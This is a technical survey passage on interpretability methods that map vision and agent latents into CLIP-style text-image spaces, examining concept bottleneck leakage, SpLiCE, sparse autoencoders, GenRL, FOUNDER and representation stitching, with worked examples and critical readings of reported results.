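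Moayeri and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model from a ResNet-50 with an affine map into CLIP. They computed concept scores for the 28 attributes of RIVAL10 and trained a linear layer to predict the ten classes from them. The model reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% achieved with the true attribute labels. The concept scores could also help explain errors. In one case the model misclassified a truck as a ship, and "blue" was the concept that contributed most to the "ship" prediction. The truck stood under a blue sky, and photographs of ships usually contain a lot of blue.

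It is unclear whether the 93.8% result means that each score measures the attribute it is named for. The attribute scores had an average AUROC of only 0.8, yet they predicted the class almost as well as perfect labels did. The linear layer may have averaged out errors across 28 correlated attributes, or the scores may contain information about the class beyond the named attributes (leakage). *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as extra information about the task, or about other concepts, that reaches the prediction through a concept's representation.

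RIVAL10 can't settle the question, because a model with honest scores and a model with leaky ones could both reach about 94%.

### Nonsense concepts

A more informative test uses concepts that are meaningless or unrelated to the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built linear bottlenecks for 100 ImageNet classes, first using random strings such as "yeoxs" as the concepts and then using terms from Roman law. Both versions reached more than 85% accuracy.

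They explain this by the fact that two linear layers in a row amount to one. If the columns of C are the concept vectors and V is the final layer, the class scores are

$$V\,C^{\top}(Wz+b)=(VC^{\top}W)\,z+\text{constant}$$

apart from the division by lengths in the cosine. Training V can therefore produce an ordinary linear classifier on the latent z, whatever the concepts are called.

The doors show how this happens. With "key" at (0, 0.8, 0.6), the three concept vectors are independent, and a weighted sum of the scores recovers the missing coordinate:

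$$\frac{s_{\text{key}}-s_{\text{wall}}+0.6\,s_{\text{door}}}{0.6}$$

This value is 0.6 for the locked door and −0.6 for the unlocked one. A bottleneck model could detect locked doors perfectly without the word "locked" in its vocabulary, but its explanation would be that a locked door resembles a key and doesn't resemble a wall.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the general version. Suppose the latents lie in an m-dimensional subspace with basis U, and a matrix P of K random directions produces the scores s = Pz. If K is at least m, then

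$$z=U(PU)^{+}s$$

where + marks the pseudoinverse. The scores contain everything in the latent, and the final layer can undo the projection. Real latents fit this assumption only roughly. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than equally large ones with random directions.

Tapli and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the model's behaviour "independent of the concept set", which is true only if the set has enough independent directions. With 28 attributes, the RIVAL10 model could use only 28 directions of the ResNet's latents. But a linear classifier for ten classes needs at most nine, and 28 random phrases might provide them. The accuracy with random phrases would be a better comparison for the 93.8% than the accuracy with true labels.

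Explanations can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a method in which GPT-3 writes the concept list and a linear layer learns to match CLIP's scores for those concepts. When the researchers had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy went from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could differ a lot. Sammani and colleagues, who use a nonlinear head, found that general lists beat lists written by language models by 2.3 to 2.9 points on four classifiers. They attribute the difference to hallucinated associations in the generated lists. They may be right, but accuracy is weak evidence for this explanation when random strings do so well.

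One of the two remedies Tapli and colleagues propose is to put a nonlinearity between two layers of the network that predicts the concept scores, so that the whole model no longer reduces to one matrix. This makes accuracy depend more on the concept list, but it doesn't guarantee that each score measures only the concept it is named after. As with any nonlinear map, the network may also compute the features itself, which is a drawback for someone studying the source encoder.

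The other remedy checks the list before training. It standardises an image's scores, turns them into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax and computes the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all score about the same. For three concepts, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and equal probabilities give 1.10. High entropy would flag a list of Roman-law terms used for photographs of animals, but it wouldn't flag the list without "locked", because "door" stands out in both frames. The maximum entropy grows with the length of the list, so a fair comparison needs lists of similar size.

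Random words can work about as well as sensible descriptions when the class name stays in the prompt. An earlier method added details from GPT-3 to CLIP's prompts, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the scores over several details. This raised CLIP's average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the details with random words and characters ("foot loud", "jmhj") and got 58.57%. Using only the best-matching detail for each class, which should help if the details matter, made the results worse. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from averaging over many prompts.

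That experiment doesn't test a bottleneck, because the class name "waffle" alone accounts for most of the performance. Meaning did help when it resolved an ambiguity. Adding a broad category, such as "food" for waffles, to the random prompts raised the average to 59.47%. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a high score for "a round shape" explains why CLIP recognised a waffle.

### Errors inherited from CLIP

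Instead of changing the concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues also changed the final step. They used synthetic pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, where each of the 36 classes is one combination. From the latents of a small convolutional network, they trained linear layers to predict the concepts, with labels from various sources. They then predicted the class in two ways, with a trained classifier and with the true rule, under which the concepts "red", "striped" and "square" give the class "red striped square":

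| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 with text | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier's accuracy reveals none of the concept failures. With CLIP's labels, the concepts are right little more than half the time, yet the model still classifies 99% of the pictures correctly. Applying the true rule to the predicted concepts exposes the errors because the rule can't learn to compensate for them. Average concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts, seldom detected the concepts in these pictures. Since each picture lacks most of the concepts, a layer that usually predicts "absent" can probably reach an average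 accuracy of 0.85 and still be nearly useless.

Random errors did almost no damage, even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. With $\tilde c$ for the label used in training and $c^*$ for the true one, the linear layer learns the right concept if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f(x)^{\top}\big]=0$$

that is, if the errors are uncorrelated with the latents f(x). Random mistakes satisfy this on average. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it sees water does not, and the layer will learn to detect water.

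The same condition applies to text queries through an affine map. Least squares fits each target coordinate separately and is linear in the targets, so the dot product of a concept vector $c$ with the mapped latent equals the prediction from regressing CLIP's own score $c\cdot y$ on the latent. A query for "boat" is in effect a linear layer trained on CLIP's "boat" scores. If CLIP's errors depend on something the source represents, such as water, the mapped scores will reproduce them. The synthetic shapes are unlike most of CLIP's training images, so its errors are probably worse on them than on photographs. A simulated robot scene may be closer to the shapes than to photographs.

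### Bird species and their attributes

Leakage is easier to detect where the true attributes don't determine the class. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as beak shape and wing colour. Their models use a nonlinear image network to learn the attributes from human labels, without CLIP or a map. Classifiers given each photograph's true attributes identified at most 37.5% of the birds. A standard bottleneck model trained on the same kind of labels identified 58.2%, and 72.6% when all photographs of a species shared one set of labels.

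A single annotator labelled each photograph, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, and a graded score can legitimately carry more information than a yes or no. Further tests suggest, though, that much of the accuracy above 37.5% comes from elsewhere in the image. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a patch 33 pixels wide, the accuracy of a linear classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, when all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the scores for body attributes peaked near the body in only 18% of cases. The model mostly used the head, which identifies the species and hence all its labels. With labels for each photograph, the figure rose to 46%.

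They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, this lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Blurring the concept's body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using that part even though the concept score barely changed.

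Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all leakage as harmful. If a concept list is incomplete, extra information in the concept scores can make a classifier more accurate. But for someone who wants to know what an encoder represents, a score for "long beak" that mostly tracks the species is wrong, even if it classifies birds well.

### SpLiCE

SpLiCE makes the list very large and requires the selected words to add up to the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues developed it for CLIP's own image embeddings, so their results involve no map from another encoder. The method has three steps:

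1. **Build the vocabulary.** Take the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. Drop near-duplicates, meaning entries with a cosine above 0.9, and phrases whose embedding is close to the average of their two words.
2. **Centre.** Mean-centre the image embedding and the concept vectors.
3. **Fit.** Find nonnegative weights w, most of them zero, whose weighted sum of concept vectors comes close to the image embedding z:

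$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_k w_k$$

The penalty λ, usually 0.2 to 0.3, leaves about 5 to 20 words per image. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing them improved the fit slightly but brought in concepts that weren't in the pictures.

The fit handles overlapping concepts better than separate scores do. For the locked door, (0.8, 0, 0.6), with the vocabulary from the first table and λ = 0.2, "door" gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. "Wall" gets zero, although its cosine with the latent is 0.48, because "door" already accounts for nearly all of the overlap between "wall" and the latent.

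The unlocked door gets the same weights as the locked one. But the fit leaves a residual, z − Cw, which is (0.2, 0, 0.6) for the locked door and (0.2, 0, −0.6) for the unlocked one. The 0.2 comes from the penalty and disappears if one refits the selected word without the penalty. The remaining ±0.6 is the part of the embedding that the vocabulary can't express, and a plain table of scores would not show that it is missing.

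On real embeddings the residual is large. The cosine between CLIP's embedding and SpLiCE's reconstruction was often no higher than with 15,000 random vectors, even though the reconstruction kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues believe the residual is mostly non-semantic "noise", such as camera orientation or lighting, but their results show that some of it comes from missing vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species like the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

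Relations are probably also part of the residual. Bhalla and colleagues placed two photographs in opposite corners of one picture and found that a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined picture. A sum of "carton", "basket" and "above" is the same whichever object is on top, so it can't record which one is. To test whether a residual is noise, an engineer could train a classifier on the residuals to predict something that matters, such as whether the door is locked. If the classifier succeeded, the residuals would contain information that the vocabulary had missed. When latents have been mapped into the embedding space, the residual also contains the map's errors.

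How much accuracy SpLiCE keeps depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.96 | 0.96 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.270 | Ozdemir and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.530 | 0.300 | Ozdemir and colleagues |
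| CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.070 | Ozdemir and colleagues |

The two groups used different CLIP models. Bhalla and colleagues allowed 20 to 35 words per image here, while Ozdemir and colleagues used the default settings and averaged accuracy over two groups of classes, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, the sharp drop in accuracy on birds fits the explanation that common words don't distinguish species.

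Ozdemir and colleagues avoid the collapse by training the concept vectors. They start from the text embeddings and adjust them to reproduce CLIP's predictions, with a penalty for drifting away from the original phrases. This gives 0.465 on the birds. But when they put much more weight on reproducing the predictions, unrelated concepts appeared among the top entries. Even at their preferred setting, the concepts for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. After training, a vector may no longer represent the phrase used to label it.

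SpLiCE is more convincing for summarising a collection of images, where someone can check the result. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies it returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs did contain purple flowers. For kimonos it returned "doll", though every photograph showed a person. The words it selects most often are nouns, with few verbs or adjectives, which is a drawback for anyone interested in contact or motion.

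### Learning the directions first

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few active directions, needs no word list at the start. In its usual form, it computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Az+a),\qquad \hat z=Dh+d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises $\|z-\hat z\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of h. The columns of D play the part of SpLiCE's concept vectors, but the network learns them from the latents. If locked and unlocked doors differ consistently, and often enough in the training data, one of the columns may come to represent the difference.

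The columns have no names. According to Tapli and colleagues, Discover-then-Name trains the autoencoder on CLIP embeddings and then gives each direction the word with the highest cosine to it. This brings back the forced choice. In the second version of the door example, the direction (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.6 with "key" and 0 with the other two words, so the method would name it "key". The mistake is easier to catch than before, because a person can look at the images that activate the direction most and see locked doors without any keys.

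For a source other than CLIP, it seems best to train the autoencoder on the source's own latents and use the affine map only to name the learned directions. A poor map would then spoil the labels but not the directions. A direction is a difference between latents, so the map sends it to W times the direction, without the constant b. However, Bhalla and colleagues found that their word list did better on zero-shot classification than directions learned from COCO photographs by a related sparse method.

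### Decoding vectors into words

A generative language model can propose words without a fixed list of concepts. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers, which contain one weight vector per class. They rescaled each vector to match the variance of ordinary latents, mapped it into CLIP's space with the affine map, and passed the result to ZeroCap, a captioning method that uses a CLIP embedding to steer the language model GPT-2. ZeroCap completed the prompt "Image of a" with a single word.

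Two online workers compared each word with a collage of images from the class. They could answer that it described the main object, a similar object or another object common in the images, or that it was unrelated:

| Classifier | Any answer except "unrelated" | Main or similar object | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5% | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
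| DINO vision transformer | 92.2% | 76.5% | 60.5% |

The headline result, that 92% to 95% of the words were relevant, uses the most generous column, which counts "freeway" as relevant to a water tower. The two workers chose the same answer from the four options only 54% of the time. Some of the decoded words are so general that few people would call them unrelated, such as "large" for the water tower or "red" for red wine. Others are plainly wrong, such as "glucose" for a ballpoint pen. Having workers rate words shuffled between classes would show how much of the 92% to 95% comes from lenient judging.

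Class vectors are also among the easiest things to decode, because each stands for a kind of object that already has a name, and the classifier's training pushed it away from all the others. The test doesn't show that the method could find a word for a locked door or a slipping grip. ZeroCap also always returns a word, so the choice is still forced, but from GPT-2's vocabulary instead of one an engineer chose.

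An engineer could instead decode the difference between the average latents of two groups of frames, such as those showing doors that opened and those showing doors that didn't. The subtraction would remove most of what the groups share, leaving mainly their differences to decode. However, the engineer would have to know which frames to compare, and ZeroCap is designed to decode image embeddings rather than differences between averages.

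## From vision encoders to the latent states of agents

An image classifier computes its latent from one image, so CLIP's embedding of that image is a natural target for a linear map. An agent's latent usually depends on earlier images too. DreamerV3's latent, for example, includes a running memory of earlier inputs and actions, and it is trained to predict rewards as well as images. It may therefore encode an object that has gone out of view, the last few actions or the upcoming reward. The current frame shows none of these, and the map is usually fitted to reproduce only that frame's embedding.

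### What a single frame cannot teach the map

In a common memory test, an agent starts in a room with either a key or a ball, goes down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. Suppose its latent has two numbers. The first is its position, 0 at the start of the corridor and 2 near the end. The second is 1 if the room held a key and −1 if it held a ball. The corridor looks the same either way, so the target embeddings (invented here) depend only on position:

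| Situation | Latent z | Embedding of the frame y |
|---|---|---|
| Start of corridor, key | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Start of corridor, ball | (0, −1) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| End of corridor, key | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| End of corridor, ball | (2, −1) | (0.6, 0.1) |

Least squares gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\-0.2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The map reproduces all four embeddings exactly, so R² is 1, but R² does not measure how much of the source the map keeps. The column for the memory is zero because the memory doesn't covary with anything in the target. The map therefore sends the latents (2, 1) and (2, −1) to the same point, so every phrase matches them equally well, even though the difference between them determines which object the agent will choose.

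A nonlinear head trained with squared error would do no better. Its best output for a latent is the average embedding of the frames that occur with it, and here that average is the same for both memories.

In real data the memory usually correlates with something visible, so the column is not exactly zero. Suppose someone fits the map only on frames from the end of the corridor, recorded after a trained agent has walked up to the matching object. Every frame with a key in view then comes with a memory of a key. If the latent stores the visible object and the remembered one as equally large numbers, a ridge penalty splits the weight evenly between them. In the empty corridor, a remembered key would then raise the score for "key" about half as much as a visible one, and someone reading the score could not tell whether the agent was seeing a key or remembering one.

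One could train the map to recover information about the first room by changing the target, pairing each corridor latent with the embedding of a frame from twenty steps earlier. An image can't show expected reward, but a regression from the latents to recorded rewards would give a direction for it without CLIP.

Single frames also lack information about speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained nonlinear probes to predict physical quantities from the latents of world models that control a pole on a moving cart. When two of the models received three frames at a time, the error for velocities was 10–11% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled values. With one frame it was about 130%, so the latents held no usable information about velocity. A CLIP embedding of one frame has the same limitation when it is the target of a linear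 map. An agent's latent may well distinguish a falling pole from one swinging up, but training the map to match the frame's embedding doesn't reward it for preserving that difference.

Some agents are better suited to affine maps than others. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes R2-Dreamer, which is trained partly to match a linear projection of its latents to its own encoder's embedding of the current frame. This training favors latents from which a linear map can recover information about the frame, though the target is the agent's own embedding rather than CLIP's.

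### Predicted latents

A map fitted on latents that a Dreamer-type model infers from real frames may work worse on latents the model predicts without them. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) describes the same mismatch in Dreamer's own image decoder, which is trained on latents based on real frames and then used to decode predicted ones.

With an affine map, the effect of a wrong prediction is easy to write down. If z is the latent inferred from the real frame and $\hat z$ the predicted one, then

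$$W\hat z+b=(Wz+b)+W(\hat z-z)$$

The error in the mapped prediction is W times the original prediction error, so errors matter most in the directions that W amplifies. A nonlinear head has no such simple relation between the two errors, and its output for unfamiliar latents is harder to anticipate.

Prediction errors can be large even in agents that perform well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had world models predict future latents from recorded actions, then computed R² between these predictions and the latents later inferred from the real frames. On the cart-and-pole task, R² after ten steps was 97% for LeWM, 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and reconstructs no images. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks despite inaccurate predictions. LeWM predicted accurately but earned only 151 points on the cart-and-pole task, compared with 757 for a version that received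 the true physical state instead of images.

They then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with the predicted latents alone. With image inputs, the score dropped sharply on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. The removed networks had been compensating for bad predictions, so part of the agent's competence lay outside the latents, and no map from the latents could recover it.

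*VPFlow* (2026) trains predictions to have the right value for reaching a goal, without requiring them to match the latents of real frames. The predicted latents left the region that real ones occupy, but the agent could still reach its goal. Compared with those of a model trained to match latents, the predictions were farther from the real latents but closer to them in value. A text query on such a prediction could return nonsense even when the planner used the prediction successfully.

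Fitting the map on predicted latents, paired with the frames that actually followed, reduces the mismatch. Reporting R² separately for one step ahead, five steps ahead and so on would also help, because a single R² for observed latents is weak evidence of how well the map fits the predictions a planner compares.

### Describing the scene with CLIP

Researchers have connected agents to text-image embedding spaces in three ways. Some embed the agent's camera image with CLIP, some map the agent's latent state into the text-image space, and others map embeddings from that space into the agent's latent space.

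Embedding the camera image is the simplest approach, but it captures only the scene, not the agent's internal state. Two agents that see the same corridor get identical scores even if one remembers a key and the other a ball. The approach also needs an image, so it can't be applied to a predicted situation unless the world model can generate one.

*Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement to build an agent's memory out of words. At each step, CLIP embeds the image and retrieves the closest words from a fixed vocabulary. A frozen language model compresses these words into a vector, which the policy receives along with features of the current image from a separate small network. A person can check what the agent stored by reading the words that enter the memory, but can't read the vector that the language model produces from them.

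On the key-and-ball test, CLIP mostly retrieved "miner" for the ball and "narrow" for the key. The agent still learned the task, faster than DreamerV3 and to about the same level. The wrong words did no harm because CLIP consistently gave the two objects different ones. The scores can therefore preserve a distinction even when no word describes it correctly, which is the reverse of the corridor example. When Paischer and colleagues replaced CLIP's retrieval with an arbitrary assignment of images to words, performance fell drastically.

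Word memories worked best on more realistic pictures. In one test, the agent sees a stream of objects and reports whether each has appeared before, which can require remembering up to 50 of them. The agent learned the task within 10 million steps, whereas the two Dreamer versions did no better than always giving the same answer.

In one ablation, Paischer and colleagues replaced the small network that processes the current image with CLIP's image encoder, which would have made that input readable too. Performance on the key-and-ball test dropped, apparently because the policy needed features that it had learned for the task and could not get as easily from CLIP. Describing such an agent from CLIP's encoding of its camera image would miss those features.

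### GenRL and WM-CLIP

In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) tried both directions of mapping on the same world model. They wanted to train simulated walkers and a kitchen robot from prompts such as "spider running fast", using recorded frames and actions without rewards or captions. Their world model resembles Dreamer, except that its encoder processes one frame at a time, so the $s_t$ part of the latent represents a single frame and $h_t$ holds all the history. To embed text, they used InternVideo2, which maps sentences and eight-frame clips into a shared space.

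GenRL maps from the text-video space into the latent space, using two networks:

1. **The connector** takes the embedding e of a clip and generates a sequence of latents. It is a recurrent network, trained to match the distribution q that the world model's encoder infers from the clip's frames $x_t$:

$$L_{conn}=\sum_t D_{KL}\big[\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},e)\,\|\,q(s_t\mid x_t)\,\big]$$

2. **The aligner** deals with the modality gap. The connector only ever receives video embeddings in training, and a prompt's text embedding lies elsewhere. Mazzaglia and colleagues had no sentences to train with, so they added random noise ε to video embeddings and trained a small nonlinear network f to undo it, minimising $\|e-f(e+\varepsilon)\|^2$. They assume that a sentence's embedding will look to the aligner like a noisy version of a matching clip's.

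A prompt then passes through the text encoder, the aligner and the connector, which produces eight target latents. The policy trains on simulated experience, and its reward is the cosine between the simulated latents and the targets after both pass through a linear layer. The world model's decoder can also render the targets, so a user can check how the system interpreted a prompt before training a policy.

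WM-CLIP, a baseline in the same paper, goes from the latent to the text-video space:

$$\hat e_t=f(s_t,h_t)$$

Here f is a four-layer nonlinear network trained with squared error to predict the embedding of the current video clip. The reward is the cosine similarity between the predicted embedding $\hat e_t$ and the prompt's text embedding. The pairing, fitting and querying steps are the same as for image classifiers, except that the map is nonlinear and the target is a video embedding.

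Mazzaglia and colleagues also ran WM-CLIP with SigLIP embeddings of single images as the target. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an expert, on tasks that the recorded data included:

| Task | WM-CLIP, single images | WM-CLIP, video | GenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Quadruped, standing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walker, running | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
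| Cheetah, running | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Kitchen, opening the microwave | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen, turning on a burner | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With a single-image target, the walker and the quadruped learned to stand but failed to learn to run. The lack of motion in the target could explain the running failures, but not the failure of the microwave task, since a single frame can show an open microwave. SigLIP and InternVideo2 also differ in much more than the number of frames.

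The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 could come from mapping text into the latent space rather than the reverse, from differences in the reward, or from both. GenRL compares whole sequences and shifts them in time until they match best, while WM-CLIP scores one embedding at a time. Both scores measure how well the trained policies performed, so they are only indirect evidence of whether any single latent got the right description.

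WM-CLIP is the more relevant half of the experiment for reading an agent's latents. Its 0.70 result shows that a Dreamer-type latent, including an imagined one, contains enough information for a nonlinear network to predict useful video embeddings. The connector, the aligner and the WM-CLIP network are all nonlinear, so the experiment doesn't show how well a linear map would work. The paper doesn't test this, though it would be easy to replace WM-CLIP's four layers with one affine map.

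The aligner had very different effects in the two directions. Without it, GenRL's average across all domains fell from 0.76 to 0.17. WM-CLIP, which normally has no aligner, averaged 0.67 without one and 0.68 with one. A text embedding given to the connector as input is unlike anything the connector was trained on. WM-CLIP only uses the text embedding as a fixed direction to compare latents with, and there the gap seems to have had little effect on the average score. This is some evidence that ranking many latents by one phrase can work despite the gap, though it comes from a nonlinear map and a video model.

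### FOUNDER

GenRL's targets lack history because $s_t$ represents one frame. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FOUNDER* that this limits GenRL to matching appearances. Their system maps a video embedding to the complete latent, including the recurrent part, and uses the result as a goal. A second network must recover the video embedding from the mapped latent, which discourages the map from discarding information. Both networks are nonlinear. The reward is an estimate, learned from recorded sequences, of the number of steps between the current latent and the goal.

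They reran both of the earlier methods on 19 tasks, with InternVideo2 throughout. They also checked how well each method's reward ranked recorded behaviour on seven tasks, compared with the true reward:

| Method | Task score | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| GenRL | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| FOUNDER with cosine reward | 0.52 | −0.02 |

GenRL's lead over WM-CLIP shrinks to 0.03 here, and WM-CLIP's reward follows the true one much more closely. GenRL also compares in the latent space and scored about the same as WM-CLIP, so Wang and colleagues' own figures hardly support their reading of WM-CLIP's low score as a sign that the comparison should happen there. The table's last row suggests that the history in the goal is not enough either. FOUNDER needs the estimate of steps, but giving GenRL a similar estimate didn't help (0.59).

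One GenRL agent waved its arm near a light switch without turning on the light, and FOUNDER agents with the cosine reward sometimes stood still when they were supposed to run. A latent can have a high cosine with a target because most of the scene is right, even if the one thing the prompt asks for is missing. Similarly, the robot with the carton could get a high score for "touching the basket" when the carton is only close to the basket.

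### Predicting inside a text-video space

A world model that predicts directly in the feature space of a text-video model needs no map afterwards. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds one on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which was designed for finding videos by text. The vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B turns a clip into many vectors, and a second network pools them into a single embedding that can be compared with text embeddings. Both networks stay frozen, and the only new part is a nonlinear predictor. Given the current frame and drawings of the arm's planned positions, it predicts the vectors that the encoder would produce for the resulting clip. The pooling network then embeds the prediction, and the planner executes the motion whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the instruction.

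The main test used four cubes and three printed pictures on a table, with instructions that required general knowledge to identify the right cube and destination. At each decision the planner chose among twelve recorded motions. It completed 87% of 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions. Ten robot policies, most of them fine-tuned from vision-language models on the same demonstrations, averaged 22%.

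Li and colleagues also replaced the predictions with the real future clips, which tests the embedding space itself. Success was 93% with the 8-billion-parameter model, 33% with a smaller model from the same family and 0% with a CLIP-style video encoder, so even a perfect map into the CLIP-style space would have been useless for these tasks. The twelve motions involve the same objects and differ in which cube goes where, and text-image models often handle such differences badly. When a query fails, it makes sense to run it on real images of the outcome before blaming the map.

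Another variant predicted the pooled embedding directly instead of the many vectors that precede it. It matched the full method on the training tasks (92%) but reached only 61% on the new ones. The WM-CLIP network and affine maps into CLIP also target a pooled embedding. Li and colleagues trained a whole predictor rather than a map on frozen latents, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test maps on scenes that differ from those used to fit them.

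The approach suits someone about to build a world model, but it can't show what an existing one represents, because it replaces that model's latents with the text-video encoder's. The same is true of Dynalang, which, according to *World Models*, extends DreamerV3 to take in and predict words as well as images.

### Do action-trained representations resemble CLIP's?

A map from an agent into CLIP's space should be easier to fit if training on actions produces representations similar to CLIP's. Milano and Nolfi (2026) studied a related question in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* by training an agent in a small grid world to imitate demonstrations of instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The agent's language network started from random weights, so only training on actions shaped its embeddings of instructions. These embeddings represent sentences rather than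 the agent's observations, so they provide only limited evidence about mapping latents.

For each of 108 instructions, Milano and Nolfi found the 15 nearest other instructions in the agent's embeddings and in another model's, and computed the overlap between the two lists. The overlap was 0.31 with CLIP's text encoder, 0.66 with the vision-language model BLIP and 0.68–0.70 with three language models, compared with 0.13 for random embeddings. They also fitted orthogonal maps from the agent's embeddings to each model's. The fit to CLIP was close to the random baseline, and the fit to the language models was somewhat better.

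They conclude that language, vision and action produce partly shared structures of meaning, but the instructions may be too uniform to support that. All 108 combine one of six verb phrases, one of six colours and one of three objects, so each instruction shares two of its three parts with twelve others. Two models that only placed sentences closer together when they had more words in common would agree on those twelve, an overlap of at least 0.80, even if neither had encoded anything about actions. A comparison with word counts would show how much of the 0.70 overlap shared words do not explain.

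The poor result for CLIP is also hard to interpret because an affine map might fit much better than an orthogonal one. But with only 108 sentences and 128-dimensional agent embeddings, an unrestricted affine map could fit every pair exactly even if the two spaces were unrelated, so a fair test would need many more instructions.

### Joining one agent's encoder to another's policy

The most direct evidence on what a strictly affine map preserves for an agent comes from an experiment without text. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split trained agents in two after the convolutional layers. They then used an affine map to connect one agent's encoder to the controller of another, which had trained with different random weights, different colours or a different version of the task. They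 did not train either half any further.

Fitting the map required pairs of images showing the same situation in both versions of the game, made either by recolouring recorded images or by replaying the same actions from the same starting point. Each input was a stack of four frames, and the target was another agent's latent for the same stack. The latents on both sides could therefore represent speed, so the limits of single-frame targets don't apply here.

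In a car-racing game, the map, which consists of a matrix and a constant vector, carried over the information the controllers needed to steer. With the map, encoders trained on green, red or blue backgrounds scored between 746 and 859 points when paired with other agents' controllers, which Ricciardi and colleagues describe as comparable to intact agents. Without it, the same combinations scored between −4 and 252. An encoder trained with a more distant camera did somewhat worse with the map, scoring between 626 and 762.

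In a game where the agent lands a spacecraft, the same method mostly failed. At normal gravity, intact agents scored 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one. The joined agents scored between 8 and 52 with a map and −390 or lower without one, so the map helped but fell far short of producing reliable landings. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, the joined agents scored below −200.

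The mapped latents nonetheless looked accurate, with an average cosine of between about 0.92 and 0.99 across the two games when compared with the other agent's own latents of the same situations. But two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart. If the latents for "just above the ground" and "touching the ground" differ by less than that, the map's error can hide the difference. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small errors push the landing off course until the craft crashes. In the racing game, by contrast, the agent can often correct a slightly wrong steering command a moment later.

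Mapping between the two agents in either game is easier than mapping into CLIP, because the agents share an architecture and nearly the same task, whereas CLIP learned from captioned photographs. The success at racing shows that an affine map between closely related spaces can preserve the information a policy uses. The landing results show that a cosine similarity near 1 doesn't guarantee this.

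A similar test would work for a map into a text-image space. An engineer could map an agent's latents into CLIP's space, map them back with a second regression and run the agent's policy on the result. If the reward fell sharply, the two mappings would have lost information the policy depends on, even if the concept scores looked sensible.

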